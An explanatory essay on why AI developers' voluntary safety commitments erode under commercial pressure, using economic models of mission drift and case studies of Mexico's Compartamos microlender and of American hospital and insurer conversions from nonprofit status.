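# Why AI companies' voluntary safety commitments weaken under commercial pressure

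## Voluntary commitments and the pressures on them

A voluntary commitment is a restriction or duty that a company sets itself and can change without breaking a law. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have made many, including promises not to sell to certain users, such as armed forces, not to build certain things, such as weapons, and to stop if their models become too dangerous. In July 2023 a group of developers agreed commitments with the White House, and more followed at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Several companies also publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company will test for and respond to catastrophic risks from its models. These companies include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind; and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021.

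Companies have since loosened, deleted or added exceptions to many of these promises, often while the business that the promises ruled out was growing. Researchers who study charities, hospitals and lenders have long called this pattern mission drift, meaning a lasting shift in an organisation's actions away from its stated social purpose, often towards what makes money. Money is the obvious explanation, but companies also change rules for reasons that have little to do with revenue, and they have kept some promises despite strong financial incentives to abandon them.

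### Who can hold a company to its word

Commitments differ most in who, if anyone, can enforce them against the company that made them.

| Kind | What it contains | Who can enforce it against the company |
|---|---|---|
| Published principles | General statements of what the company will and will not do | Nobody, though staff can resign and customers can leave |
| Usage policy | Rules for what customers may do with the company's models | Nobody; the company enforces it against customers |
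| Safety framework | Tests for catastrophic risk and the responses to them | The company itself, apart from some legal reporting duties |
| Contract terms | Limits in an agreement with a customer, supplier or investor | The other party, if it wants the limit kept |
| Legal form | Nonprofit status, a public purpose in the charter, or a trust with power over the board | Courts, and whoever holds the rights that the form creates |

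Contract terms are often weaker than they look. A supplier makes a promise to the public when it writes a ban on some military use into a contract with a defence ministry. But the ministry is the only other party to the contract, and it is the one customer with a reason to want the ban removed. If both sides agree to delete the clause, nobody else has standing to complain.

The gap is wider for safety frameworks. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applied a three-part test of accountability: outsiders can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand a justification, and that body can impose consequences. Rost found that none of these conditions held for the voluntary commitments of the leading AI laboratories. When Anthropic revised its safety framework in May 2025, which outside observers described as a weakening, no external body had the power to object or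 penalise it. California's SB 53 now requires developers of the most capable models to report incidents, but it gives no one authority over whether they may release a model. Rost's ratings are one analyst's, and another might differ on borderline cases, but there is little room for disagreement about whether any outside body has the power to object.

Commitments built into a company's legal form are the hardest to undo, but the people who designed them usually left a way out. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) describes how Anthropic's founders made it a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. They gave control to a trust whose trustees have a duty to advance that purpose. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic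 both have a built-in conflict, because each raises billions from investors who want profit, then lets self-appointed individuals decide how much of that profit to sacrifice. Anthropic's arrangement includes what Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch", which lets a super-majority of investors remove those individuals. The table therefore also roughly ranks commitments by how many people must agree before one can be dropped; for a usage policy, the company's own management is enough.

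### When a company keeps a restriction

Suppose, to begin with, a company that cares only about money. It keeps a restriction while the profit it forgoes is smaller than the expected cost of dropping it. That cost is the loss of trust, staff or legal standing that would follow, times the chance that anyone notices the change. With F for the forgone profit, L for the loss and p for the chance of notice, the company keeps the restriction while

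F < p × L.

In a hypothetical case, a small firm gives up $2 million of profit over five years by refusing military customers. The firm estimates a 50% chance that people would notice if it dropped the ban, in which case it would lose customers and engineers worth $10 million to it over the same period. The expected cost of dropping the ban is therefore $5 million, more than the $2 million the firm would gain, so it keeps the ban. Outsiders can't tell whether it does so on principle or because of the expected loss.

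Some years later the military market has grown fiftyfold, and the firm forgoes $100 million in profit by keeping the ban. The firm has grown too, so it would lose more if someone noticed it had dropped the ban, say $100 million, ten times as much as before. At a one-half chance of notice, the expected cost of dropping the ban is $50 million, so the firm drops it. Even if discovery were certain, the loss would only equal the forgone profit. For the ban to survive at the old odds, the loss would have to exceed $200 million, twenty times its original size. The firm's values have not changed. It faces this choice every year, and a single year in which the profit outweighs the expected loss is enough to end the ban.

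Companies can weaken a commitment quietly to reduce the chance that people notice. Suppose a firm would gain $40 million from dropping a restriction but lose $100 million if people noticed. If it announces the change, people will certainly notice, so it does better to keep its word. If it instead removes one line from a long policy in an update that it describes as a clarification, the chance of notice might be one in five. The expected loss falls to $20 million, and dropping the restriction becomes profitable. The firm may face an extra penalty for concealment if it is caught, but at those odds the total loss would have to exceed $200 million to deter it. This is why silent revisions, material changes that a company's own account of the revision does not identify, matter more than their length suggests, and why researchers have begun to measure how often companies make them. Anyone who archives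 old versions of a policy and compares them with the new one increases the chance that such changes are noticed.

A company can weaken a ban by making an exception, which permits named customers or purposes but leaves the general ban in place. If one customer accounts for $80 million of a $100 million market, the company can sell to that customer, keep the ban on its website, and probably provoke much less anger than it would by repealing the ban.

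Real companies do not care only about money, or at least their founders often say so, and the rule needs a place for that. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, supply one. Their founder chooses between a "clean" action and a "dirty" one that earns more but does damage d to other people. The founder gives that damage a weight λ, between 0 (indifference) and 1 (as much weight as a dollar of profit), and chooses clean only if λ exceeds the extra profit divided by the damage. That amounts to saying that the forgone profit must be smaller than λ × d. Putting the two considerations together, a company keeps a restriction while

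F < (p × L) + (λ × d).

In the example, a firm facing $100 million of forgone profit and a $50 million expected penalty for dropping its ban would still keep it if it believed the ban prevented $120 million of harm and gave that harm half weight. The penalty and the weighted harm total $110 million, which is more than the forgone profit. Conviction can therefore sustain a promise when reputation alone would not, but the firm would still drop the ban if the forgone profit rose above $110 million.

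### Dependence, competition, decoupling and drift

So far F has been the profit from an excluded market, but it can be much larger. Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) founded resource dependence theory in *The External Control of Organizations*. The theory holds that organisations tend to follow the wishes of whoever controls the resources they need. Nienhüser explains in *Resource Dependence Theory* (2008) that a resource is critical if the organisation could not function without it, even if it makes up a tiny share of costs. An organisation depends more on a resource when it needs it badly and has few other sources. An AI developer that rents its computing power from one large investor could therefore lose more than the value of any single contract by displeasing that investor.

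Pfeffer and Salancik report two studies of firms that sell to governments. In one, Israeli managers said they would give up more return to invest in a government-created development area when the government accounted for a larger share of their firm's sales. In the other, American defence contractors that depended more on the government replied more positively to women seeking employment, at a time when the law required affirmative action. These correlations suggest that commercial dependence can also pull firms towards a social aim, depending on what the payer wants.

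The theory has gaps. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, point out that much of the theory's original evidence, on mergers and shared directors, compared whole industries, and patterns among industries may not hold among firms. Nienhüser rates the theory's empirical support highly but still finds no systematic account of when an organisation complies with a demand and when it evades one, for instance by controlling what information the other side can get. The theory does predict that a firm that gives way once will invite further demands, because others judge their chances by whether the last attempt succeeded.

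Competition can remove safety commitments from an industry even if no company abandons its own. Hannan and Freeman's population ecology (1977), which Davis and Cobb list as a rival to resource dependence theory, explains change by which organisations survive. On this view, firms with costly restrictions raise less money and grow more slowly, and eventually most of the market belongs to firms that never had any. Imitation can weaken commitments more directly. Rost argues that rivals can undercut a company's safety spending, and that when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others have a reason to follow.

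Hart and Zingales think the usual claim that competition drives out good behaviour needs qualifying, because competition can also lower the cost of restraint. Suppose a firm can make 100 units at $6 each by a dirty method or $8 each by a clean one. At a price of $10, it earns $400 with the dirty method and $200 with the clean one, so restraint costs it $200. If competition pushes the price down to $7, the clean method loses money and the firm would sooner close than use it. But the dirty method now earns only $100, so restraint costs the firm $100. Restraint now means closing, however, and Hart and Zingales concede that managers and workers who want the company to survive may see the choice differently.

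Their case of two competitors is more difficult. If one firm behaves well and loses the whole market to an unscrupulous rival, the damage happens anyway and may be worse. They leave open the moral question of whether this excuses joining in. In the inequality above, d is the harm that the restriction prevents, so a company that believes its rivals will do the thing regardless can set d near zero. Its conviction, however sincere, then adds nothing to the case for restraint. AI companies have used this argument, most prominently to explain why a promise to stop development unilaterally would be useless if others carried on.

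A company may also keep its promise in writing but stop acting on it. Sociologists call this decoupling, the separation of an organisation's public rules from what it actually does. The idea belongs to "new institutional theory", for which Davis and Cobb cite Meyer and Rowan (1977). Organisations adopt safety departments and professional codes partly because outsiders expect them, and meeting those expectations brings legitimacy, which helps attract money and staff. Applying the rules strictly would often interfere with the work, so the organisation keeps them on display, lets staff resolve problems informally, and avoids inspecting results closely. Hospitals, for example, count the patients they treat more readily than the patients they cure. Decoupling need not involve fraud, since the people involved may believe in the rules and work hard behind the scenes to get good results. Outsiders,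 too, often prefer not to look closely. Decoupling is attractive to a company under commercial pressure because the company can profit from ignoring a restriction while keeping the written commitment that protects its reputation.

The last mechanism is what Hart and Zingales call "amoral drift" in companies with many small shareholders, which happens even if most of those shareholders have a conscience. In their example, a company can earn $100 cleanly or $150 while causing $60 of pollution. Anyone who gives the pollution a weight above five-sixths would vote for the clean option. A bidder who cares only about money then offers, say, $120 for the company and announces that after winning control it will force out the remaining shareholders at $110. A shareholder who expects the bid to succeed gets more by selling at $120 than by being forced out at $110. If she expects it to fail, she can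 sell at $120 and buy back in at $100. Her few shares will almost certainly not decide the outcome, so she feels little responsibility for it and sells. The other shareholders do the same, and the bidder chooses the polluting option and gains $30. There is no pressure in the other direction, because a well-meaning buyer who paid $150 for the polluting company and cleaned it up would lose $50.

Hart and Zingales acknowledge that takeovers of this kind no longer happen in the United States, where courts have made such two-price offers difficult and poison pill defences in effect force a shareholder vote. They still expect some drift as long as boards believe, wrongly in their view, that the law requires them to maximise shareholder value.

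The theory fits AI companies only loosely. When *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, examined OpenAI and Anthropic, both were private companies with unusual boards and had deliberately weakened their shareholders' power. *Amoral Drift* attributes the pressure instead to "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits. Its main example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then took him back under pressure from the staff and from Microsoft, which was both an investor and a supplier. One episode is thin evidence for a general law, and employees may have had other reasons to want him back. But it does complicate the keep-or-drop rule. The threat that staff will leave is a large part of what deters a company from breaking its promises, but staff who hold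 shares also have a reason to leave if keeping a promise would reduce future profits.

### Nonprofit status as a promise

Some founders try to escape these pressures by giving up the right to the profits. The standard account of why this might work comes from the legal scholar Henry Hansmann. As Hwang and Lund summarise it, he argued in 1980 that nonprofits exist because of contract failure, which occurs when customers, such as patients or parents choosing a college, cannot easily judge what they are buying or bargain over it. A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not distribute it to the people who control it, so they have less to gain from cheating and customers have some reason to trust them.

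Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, turned this into a model. An entrepreneur chooses a legal form, sells a product at an agreed price, and only then decides how good to make it, knowing that no court can verify the quality. Skimping saves money but hurts the entrepreneur's reputation or conscience. The owner of a for-profit firm keeps the savings as cash, while the head of a nonprofit can take them only as perquisites, such as a better office or longer holidays, which are worth less. If the entrepreneur values the harm to conscience and reputation at $10 for each unit of quality withheld, and each further unit costs more to produce than the one before, the for-profit owner stops improving the product once the next unit costs $10. If perquisites are worth fifty cents on the dollar, the head of the nonprofit continues until the next unit costs $20. Because customers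 foresee this and pay more, even a selfish entrepreneur may choose the nonprofit form. In the terms used earlier, nonprofit status reduces what the person in charge can gain by breaking a promise, without changing the penalty for breaking it.

The main condition is that the entrepreneur cannot collect the revenue first and then pocket the profits by converting the nonprofit, or its business, into a for-profit company. Glaeser and Shleifer knew that American hospitals did convert, and they noted some abuses, but they still thought that restrictions on the use of the profits made nonprofit status a fairly credible commitment. However, they also found that the nonprofit form becomes less attractive as potential profits rise, and that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. Their model covers only the initial choice of form, but if the same calculation applies later, the organisations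 that succeed will have the strongest incentive to convert.

Some scholars dispute the contract-failure theory. Hwang and Lund observe that nonprofits control Carlsberg, Hershey and IKEA, whose customers can judge beer, chocolate and furniture for themselves, and suggest that a sincere purpose can direct and motivate managers in place of shareholders. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and objects to the theory's central comparison between what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain from cheating. The case for trusting for-profit companies with a public purpose in their charters is weaker still. Hart and Zingales doubted that anyone could enforce such a purpose, since American courts already shield directors from most suits over business decisions, and a mission is harder to measure than a share price.

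### Other reasons to change a rule

When a company drops a restriction as its market grows, its behavior is consistent with the keep-or-drop rule. But this is limited evidence for the rule, because at least three other explanations predict the same behavior.

The company may have learned that the rule was badly written. Perhaps it blocked harmless work or relied on a test nobody could carry out, and so prevented less harm than its drafters supposed (a lower d). We would then expect the company to replace it with a better-aimed rule, and ideally to have complained about the defect before it could make money by fixing it. Another possibility is that people's convictions changed. People who think it is wrong to supply an army may decide within a decade, after a war or a change of government, that it is wrong to refuse. That would mean a lower λ or a different view of what counts as damage, and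 it should affect decisions that bring in no money as well as those that do.

Or a government may have pressured the company. An official who threatens it with exclusion, investigation or new legislation gives it a reason to drop the restriction that is separate from the profit in the excluded market. Government pressure is the hardest of the three to separate from revenue because, in military cases, the government is often the customer too. Any buyer can take its business elsewhere, but a ministry that also threatens the company's dealings with everyone else is using state power.

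These explanations can also combine. In resource dependence theory, as Nienhüser describes it, outside parties that supply critical resources control an organisation largely by influencing who gets its top posts. A company may then change its rules because its leaders sincerely hold different convictions, but have those leaders because of who funds it. Interviews with the leaders would not reveal the funders' influence.

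Finally, changes in a company's written policy and changes in its practice need different evidence. Archived policies show what a company promised on a given date, while contracts, sales and product releases show what it did. A company can delete a ban and still refuse the customers it used to exclude, or keep the ban and serve them through an exception, a partner or a generous reading of one word. Mission drift is a shift in actions, so a policy's text alone can suggest it but can't prove it or rule it out.

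## Microfinance lenders that took on investors

Microfinance lenders make very small loans, usually without collateral, to people whom ordinary banks turn away. The practice became famous through the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, where the economist Muhammad Yunus lent to small groups of borrowers who were responsible for one another's debts. Many early lenders were charities that relied on donations and said their purpose was to reduce poverty. *The Growth and Commercial Evolution of Microfinance* (2020) divides the forty years since then into four phases. Lenders first showed that the model could be profitable and grow, then built the institutions to support it, then gained access to international capital markets. In the last phase, charities converted into finance companies and commercial banks.

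This history made microfinance the main testing ground for ideas about mission drift. Hundreds of lenders in dozens of countries sold much the same product, professed much the same aim, and replaced donations with commercial capital at different times. Many also gave their accounts to rating agencies or a shared database, so researchers could compare them.

Microfinance lenders had reason to drift away from the poorest borrowers, because a small loan takes a loan officer about as much work as a larger one. In June 2008 the Star Tribune reported that Compartamos, a Mexican lender, spent around $152 a year on each client, with an average loan of $450, or 34 cents for every dollar lent. If the same client borrowed $900 and cost no more to serve, the figure would be 17 cents. A lender can therefore cut its costs per dollar lent by finding people who want bigger loans, and those people tend to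 be less poor. *A Model of Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions* (2008) adds the effect of funders. A lender can accept lower returns while its donors share its aim of reaching the poorest. Once a funder who wants profit offers money on competitive terms, the lender has to consider moving some of its lending to larger loans.

### Compartamos

Compartamos began in 1990 as a charity that made tiny loans to poor women, mainly in the Mexican countryside. The fullest account of what followed is *Reflections on the Compartamos Initial Public Offering* (2007), which Richard Rosenberg wrote for the Consultative Group to Assist the Poor (CGAP). CGAP promotes financial services for poor people and had given Compartamos $2 million.

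In 1995 Mexico had a sharp devaluation and a burst of inflation. Compartamos raised its effective annual interest rate above 100% so that repayments would still cover its costs. When inflation subsided, the founders discussed lowering the rate, but they were free to choose because they had few direct competitors. They kept it high and used the profits to expand, aiming to reach a million poor women as soon as possible.

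In 2000 the charity and other investors set up a for-profit finance company to do the lending, since it could raise commercial money that a charity could not. Two of the other investors also had a public purpose. They were the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for private investment, and ACCION, an American nonprofit that supports microlenders and bought its stake with money from earlier development grants. The number of borrowers had been growing by 24% a year before the conversion and grew by 46% a year afterward, from about 64,000 in 2000 to 616,000 at the end of 2006.

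Compartamos kept its interest rate high. In 2005 it collected interest equal to 86% of its average outstanding loans, compared with about 31% at a typical microlender. Clients also paid value-added tax, which raised their cost above 100%.

On 20 April 2007 the owners sold about 30% of the company on the Mexican stock exchange for roughly $450 million, mostly to mainstream international fund managers.

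| Seller | Stake before the sale | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| The Compartamos charity | 39.2% | Over $100 million |
| ACCION | 18.1% | About $135 million |
| IFC | 10.6% | About $40 million |
| Directors, managers and other private Mexican investors | 32.2% | Over $150 million |

The bank received none of this money, because it issued no new shares. Between 1998 and 2000 the owners had paid about $6 million for everything they held. The sale valued the company at more than $1.5 billion, about what $6 million would become if it doubled every year for eight years. Buyers paid twelve times the shares' book value, which surprised even the sellers. As late as December 2006, ACCION had expected them to pay three times book value.

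### The dispute over the profits

CGAP concluded that, contrary to many people's first suspicion, aid money had mostly not ended up with private investors. The grants had gone to nonprofits, which used some of the money to buy shares and kept the gains for public purposes. The private investors had paid for their own shares. Some of the windfall was also unrelated to borrowers. International funds wanted Mexican shares and had few to choose from, and the new banking licence was expected to bring cheap deposits.

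Rosenberg objected to the rest of the windfall, which came from charging borrowers more than the loans cost to make. For every dollar on loan in 2005, Compartamos took in about 88 cents, including a little investment income. Running costs absorbed 36 cents, interest on its own borrowing 14, bad loans 3 and taxes 11, which left 24 cents of profit. By CGAP's calculation, if Compartamos had settled for the 15% return on equity normal at Mexican banks, it could have cut its interest rate by about a fifth, from 86% to 68%. Most of the 86% reflected the expense of making tiny loans in a country where staff are not cheap.

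The conversion changed who gained from that choice. While Compartamos was a charity, high rates meant that existing clients paid for the expansion to future ones, which CGAP thought defensible because the surplus could only be spent on poor Mexicans. After 2000 the company still reinvested most of its profits, but they now belonged to shareholders, who could collect them by selling their shares. Glaeser and Shleifer's case for trusting nonprofits depends on the founders being unable to do this. The private owners did not simply take the charity's savings, since the company had paid a premium for the charity's loans and was still a risky investment in 1998. Even so, the same pricing policy that began as a way to help more poor women later made a few people rich.

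Compartamos answered that only high profits could have paid for such fast growth. Rosenberg doubted this because development agencies and socially minded funds were competing to invest in well-run microlenders after 2000, and Compartamos owed only $1.35 for every dollar of equity, so it could probably have borrowed more. Issuing new shares would have diluted the existing owners' stakes, and they would have had to weigh that loss against cheaper loans for clients. Rosenberg admitted that he had not seen the company's internal deliberations. He also allowed for a better motive, since the founders wanted commercial investors to treat microfinance as real banking, which they thought was the way to reach huge numbers of clients.

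Nonprofits and a public institution, all committed to development, held two-thirds of Compartamos's shares. In the English text reprinted in Salon's *Cashing in on extreme poverty* (2007), Rosenberg asks why these shareholders did not insist on more weight for clients' interests, and calls this "more troubling than most of the others". CGAP accepted some of the blame. Its 1996 grant had set no conditions on future interest rates or profits because CGAP had assumed that the founders' motives, or else competition, would keep both reasonable. *What Would Leland Stanford Do?* (Lewis, 2007) quotes a CGAP case study from two years before the sale that cited Compartamos as proof that a lender could serve poor people profitably and stay true to its mission.

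Yunus was much harsher. In a BusinessWeek interview republished by NextBillion as *Online Extra* (2007), he said microcredit was created to fight the moneylender, "not to become the money lender", and asked the reporter not to mention Compartamos alongside it. His own bank, Grameen, charged 20%. Comparing the two lenders' rates favors Grameen, because loan officers cost far more in Mexico than in Bangladesh, and Mexican microlenders charged 81% on average.

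Carlos Danel, who ran Compartamos with Carlos Labarthe, replied that its rates had fallen by 30% in six years as it became more efficient. The following year, the two founders gave a fuller defence in *A Letter to Our Peers*. They wrote that microfinance must pay its own way and that its main contribution is to expand the market, giving excluded people opportunities they would otherwise lack. They conceded that there was "no agreement" on how much profit was appropriate (quoted in NextBillion, *Mexican microfinance institution Compartamos breaks silence on IPO*, 2008).

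Growth on that scale is a serious argument, and clients did keep returning. The World Bank's *Muhammad Yunus challenges Compartamos bank* reports that 88% came back for another loan. CGAP also took repeat borrowing and prompt repayment as signs that the loans were useful, but noted that nobody would accept such reasoning about cigarettes. Growth did not obviously require such high rates, however. A Compartamos regional manager told BusinessWeek that cutting the 4% monthly rate by one percentage point would let him add 1,000 borrowers to the 5,600 in his territory. That was only one manager's guess, but if he was right, cheaper loans would have served the mission as the founders defined it.

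CGAP expected competition to bring profits down eventually, and they have fallen. Alpha Spread's *Gentera SAB de CV* puts return on equity at Gentera, the group that now owns Compartamos, at 24.8%, less than half the 55% Compartamos earned in 2006. The comparison is rough, since the group now includes other businesses and a bank in Peru. Gentera still lends largely to the people it set out to serve. IFC, one of the sellers in 2007, approved a new investment in the Peruvian bank in 2026 and reported that women's businesses made up 76% of the bank's clients.

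### What loan size can show

The complaint against Compartamos was mainly about price, but most research on drift in microfinance is about whether lenders abandon poor clients for richer ones. Few lenders record their clients' incomes, so researchers usually look at average loan size instead and assume that poorer people borrow less.

By that measure Compartamos drifted a long way, as its average loan rose from $127 in 1999 to $440 in 2006. Rosenberg doubted that this meant it had turned away from the poor. The company had decided that its limit on first loans was needlessly low, and when it offered a range of sizes, almost every client immediately took the largest. The old average had reflected the lender's caution more than its clients' poverty. Rosenberg would have wanted to see Compartamos moving its branches into richer neighbourhoods before concluding that it had abandoned poor clients.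 Its loans were also still very small by international standards, averaging 5.4% of Mexican income per head in 2005, compared with a typical 43.5% for microlenders worldwide. That comparison is less reassuring than it looks because Mexico is unequal, so a loan can be tiny relative to average income and still go to someone who is far from the poorest.

Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch (2007), in *Financial Performance and Outreach*, point out that loans should also grow when lending succeeds, because clients become richer and borrow more. They use the term mission drift only when a lender changes the kind of new clients it takes on or turns towards its wealthier existing clients. Szafarz and Armendáriz (2009), in *Microfinance Mission Drift*, add a third possibility, cross-subsidy, in which a lender takes on better-off clients and uses the profit from their loans to cover losses on the smallest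 loans.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 poor clients who each borrow $100. A few years later its average loan has doubled to $200. Any of these histories would produce that figure:

| What happened | Loans now | Average loan | Original clients still borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients prospered | 1,000 loans of $200 | $200 | 1,000 |
| The lender replaced half of them with richer people | 500 of $100 and 500 of $300 | $200 | 500 |
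| The lender added richer people to support the rest | 1,000 of $100 and 500 of $400 | $200 | 1,000 |

In the last case, if the lender loses $5 a year on each small loan and makes $10 on each large one, its $5,000 profit on the richer clients covers its $5,000 loss on the poor ones. Without the richer clients, it would need a donor to keep lending to the poor. An outsider who sees only the average can't tell this lender from the one that dropped 500 people, and Szafarz and Armendáriz conclude that existing empirical studies couldn't either. Contrasting Latin America with South Asia, they also warn that a lender in a region with few very poor people can look as if it has drifted when it has not.

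The average loan size can also mislead when it doesn't change. It would stay the same if a lender doubled its interest rate but kept the same clients and loan sizes.

### Comparing lenders across countries

Cull and colleagues had data on 124 lenders in 49 countries, mostly from 2002, with one observation for each. The lenders had volunteered their accounts and were keener than most on covering their own costs, so the sample probably understates how hard it is to make money from poor clients. At first sight profit and mission did not conflict, as lenders that covered their costs did not make significantly larger loans than those that relied on subsidy. But the sample mixed very different businesses:

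| Type of lender | Number | Average loan | Women among borrowers | Return on assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lends to individuals | 56 | $1,220 | 46% | 1% |
| Lends to small groups that share liability | 48 | $431 | 75% | −5% |
| Village banks, each one large self-governing group | 20 | $149 | 88% | −8% |

Only the lenders to individuals made money on average, and they reached the fewest women and made by far the largest loans. Village banks drew more than a third of their funding from subsidies. Among the individual lenders, though, those that covered their costs made smaller loans, relative to national income, than those that did not, and lent more to women. The larger individual lenders made bigger loans by this measure and lent less to women, and there was some sign that the older ones did too. That would fit lenders drifting toward richer clients as they grow, but the data come from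 a single point in time and can't show whether any lender changed. The large lenders may have served richer clients from the start and grown large for that reason.

Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance mission drift?*, followed 379 lenders in 74 countries over several years, using rating agencies' data from 1998 to 2008. After adjusting for local prices, they found that the average loan was slightly smaller in 2007 than in 1999, although income per head in developing countries had almost doubled. Lenders had not moved towards individual loans or city customers either, though they reported a weaker preference for lending to women. Mersland and Strøm concluded that the industry as a whole had not drifted from its mission.

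Mersland and Strøm did find the pressure that would cause drift. Lenders with higher profit per client made larger loans, and so did lenders with higher costs per client. On a common scale, the effect of cost was 0.85 and that of profit 0.54. They therefore argued that inefficiency threatens the mission more than the pursuit of profit does, and that falling costs had offset the effect of profit. That conclusion is weaker than the finding about the industry average. A bigger loan naturally brings in more profit and takes more money to administer, so loan size could easily be driving profit and cost instead. They tried to correct for this by using earlier years' figures and national economic data to isolate the part of profit and cost that loan size could not have caused. The correction works only if last year's profits have no other link to this year's loans, which is doubtful for lenders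 whose strategies change slowly.

They ended by calling for research on charities that had become companies. Mersland later co-wrote *From NGOs to Banks* (D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues, 2017), which examined 66 lenders that had converted. It used an event study, which measures how an organisation's figures change around a particular date. Conversion lowered the interest that lenders collected, as a share of their outstanding loans, by 3.9 percentage points. Compartamos, which kept its rate far above its costs, is therefore a poor guide to how conversion usually affects prices.

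The average loan, however, rose sharply. *From NGOs to Banks* also reports that lenders took on much more commercial debt and cut their running costs, though conversion accounted for only 1.1 percentage points of the cut. They earned less on their assets at first, but in the longer run they earned more per dollar of shareholders' equity, probably in part because each dollar now supported more borrowing. Loans may have become cheaper and larger because converted lenders passed on their savings and let existing clients borrow what they wanted, or just as easily because the lenders found richer clients, who cost less to serve per dollar lent. The 66 lenders also chose when to convert, and those that already planned to serve richer clients had more reason to convert.

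The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Converted lenders could have moved to larger loans while new charities making small loans kept the industry's average flat. Mersland and Strøm noted that lenders with small loans might have joined their sample late. The evidence on conversions is more useful for judging how investors affect an organisation with a social mission, because it follows the same lenders before and after the change in ownership. It is moderately strong evidence that conversion changes the business, but much weaker evidence that conversion pushes out poor borrowers.

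Commercial pressure can even push lenders towards poorer clients. Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch (2014) found in *Banks and Microbanks* that microlenders made smaller loans and reached more women in countries where ordinary banks had spread further. The pattern was especially strong among microlenders that relied on commercial funding and lent to individuals. A plausible reason is that the banks had already taken the better-off customers, but the evidence is correlational.

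### Governing an organisation with two aims

Research on social enterprises, businesses with a social purpose, offers a partial explanation for the silence of Compartamos's nonprofit owners. *The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) distinguishes integrated organisations, whose customers are the people they exist to help, from differentiated ones, which sell to some people to fund help for others. Compartamos is integrated, which ought to make drift from its mission less likely, since every loan is both a sale and part of that mission. But managers of both kinds must answer for financial and social results to groups with unequal power. Investors can vote or sell their shares, while a borrower with no other lender can do little about a high interest rate.

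Ebrahim and colleagues look mainly to boards for a remedy, because they see limits to what special legal forms can achieve. A board would have to watch the social results as closely as the accounts, and most microlenders have not measured those results well. CGAP noted that Compartamos, like most others, had never carried out a large comparison of borrowers with similar people who did not borrow. Its directors had a precise figure for return on equity but nothing comparable for whether the loans made anyone less poor, and the nonprofit owners could reasonably take growth in client numbers for success. CGAP had no ready remedy. It thought that a condition on interest rates in its original grant would probably have been impractical, and it mainly advised others to be more realistic about how conversion affects control.

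Mission drift may not always need correcting. *Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019) treats it as an inconsistency that outsiders perceive between what an organisation does and what it claims to be. Drift can lose an organisation support, but the organisation may also need it to survive when its surroundings change. On this view, part of the dispute over Compartamos was about what its mission had been. Yunus thought it was to protect poor people from moneylenders, which made a rate of 86% a betrayal. The founders thought it was to give excluded people access to credit, and by that measure a tenfold increase in borrowers was a great success. Because the two sides judged by different standards, the numbers could not settle the dispute. A narrower promise at the outset, such as a ceiling on profit, would have made it clearer whether the owners had kept it.

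For AI companies, the most useful part of this record is the ownership of Compartamos. Institutions with a public purpose held two-thirds of its shares, yet its interest rates stayed high. A nonprofit's stake in an AI company is therefore weak evidence of how the company will behave, unless the nonprofit has shown that it will overrule the other investors. The argument for cross-subsidy also applies to AI, since a company that accepts a customer it once refused can argue, perhaps correctly, that the revenue pays for safety research. Researchers could compare hundreds of lenders using a common measure, even a poor one, but they cannot do the same for AI because only a few companies build the most capable models and their promises differ. Competition also works differently. A rival lender can help a borrower by offering her a lower rate, but a ban on weapons work mostly protects people who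 are not the AI company's customers, and a rival without the ban does nothing for them.

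## Hospitals and health insurers that gave up nonprofit status

American hospitals leave better records than microfinance lenders, where researchers had to guess from loan sizes whether converted lenders still served poor people. The government programmes that pay for much of the hospitals' work collect data on costs, staffing and deaths. Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals also compete for the same patients, which makes them easier to compare. Cutler and Horwitz (2000), in *Converting Hospitals from Not-for-Profit to For-Profit Status*, counted 330 conversions between 1970 and 1995 among roughly 5,000 private nonprofit hospitals. Many of the Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans, nonprofit health insurers that date from the 1930s, converted a little later. Lieber (2017), in *Does Health Insurance Coverage Fall when Nonprofit Insurers Become For-Profits?*, lists 16 states where a plan became for-profit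 between 1991 and 2003. These organisations gave up a legal form that was supposed to make their promises credible, and researchers could then check what happened to prices and patients.

### What a conversion involves

A nonprofit hospital has no shareholders to buy out, so it usually converts by selling its buildings, equipment and business to a for-profit company. Federal tax law forbids private gain from charitable assets, so the proceeds must go to another charitable purpose, normally through a foundation. Cutler and Horwitz trace the 1985 sale of Wesley Medical Center in Wichita, Kansas, to the Hospital Corporation of America (HCA) for about $265 million. About $40 million of that paid off debt, about $200 million went to the Kansas Health Foundation, and most of the remainder went to a health fund of the Methodist Church, which had founded the hospital.

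The valuation matters because the price is all that the charity gets. If a company pays $200 million for a hospital worth $300 million, its shareholders gain $100 million of charitable wealth. Hospital directors are badly placed to prevent this, since most will sell only one hospital in their lives, while the buyer's executives negotiate several purchases a year. The sums were larger for insurers. Blue Cross of California gave all $3.2 billion of its assets to two new foundations. Lieber reports that disputes over insurers' assets helped defeat conversion proposals in North Carolina, Washington and Alaska. Regulators also objected to executives' bonuses, which would have totaled $120 million at CareFirst, the Blue Cross company for Maryland, Delaware and the District of Columbia.

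The state attorney general usually enforces these rules, acting for the public because a charity has no owners to complain. If donors gave money for a particular purpose, a judge must also agree that the purpose has become impossible or impractical and that the new use is as close to it as possible. Cutler and Horwitz found that attorneys general were often the only officials applying these rules, and that some were far stricter than others. Attorneys general have the same role with other charities, which is why they reviewed OpenAI's restructuring.

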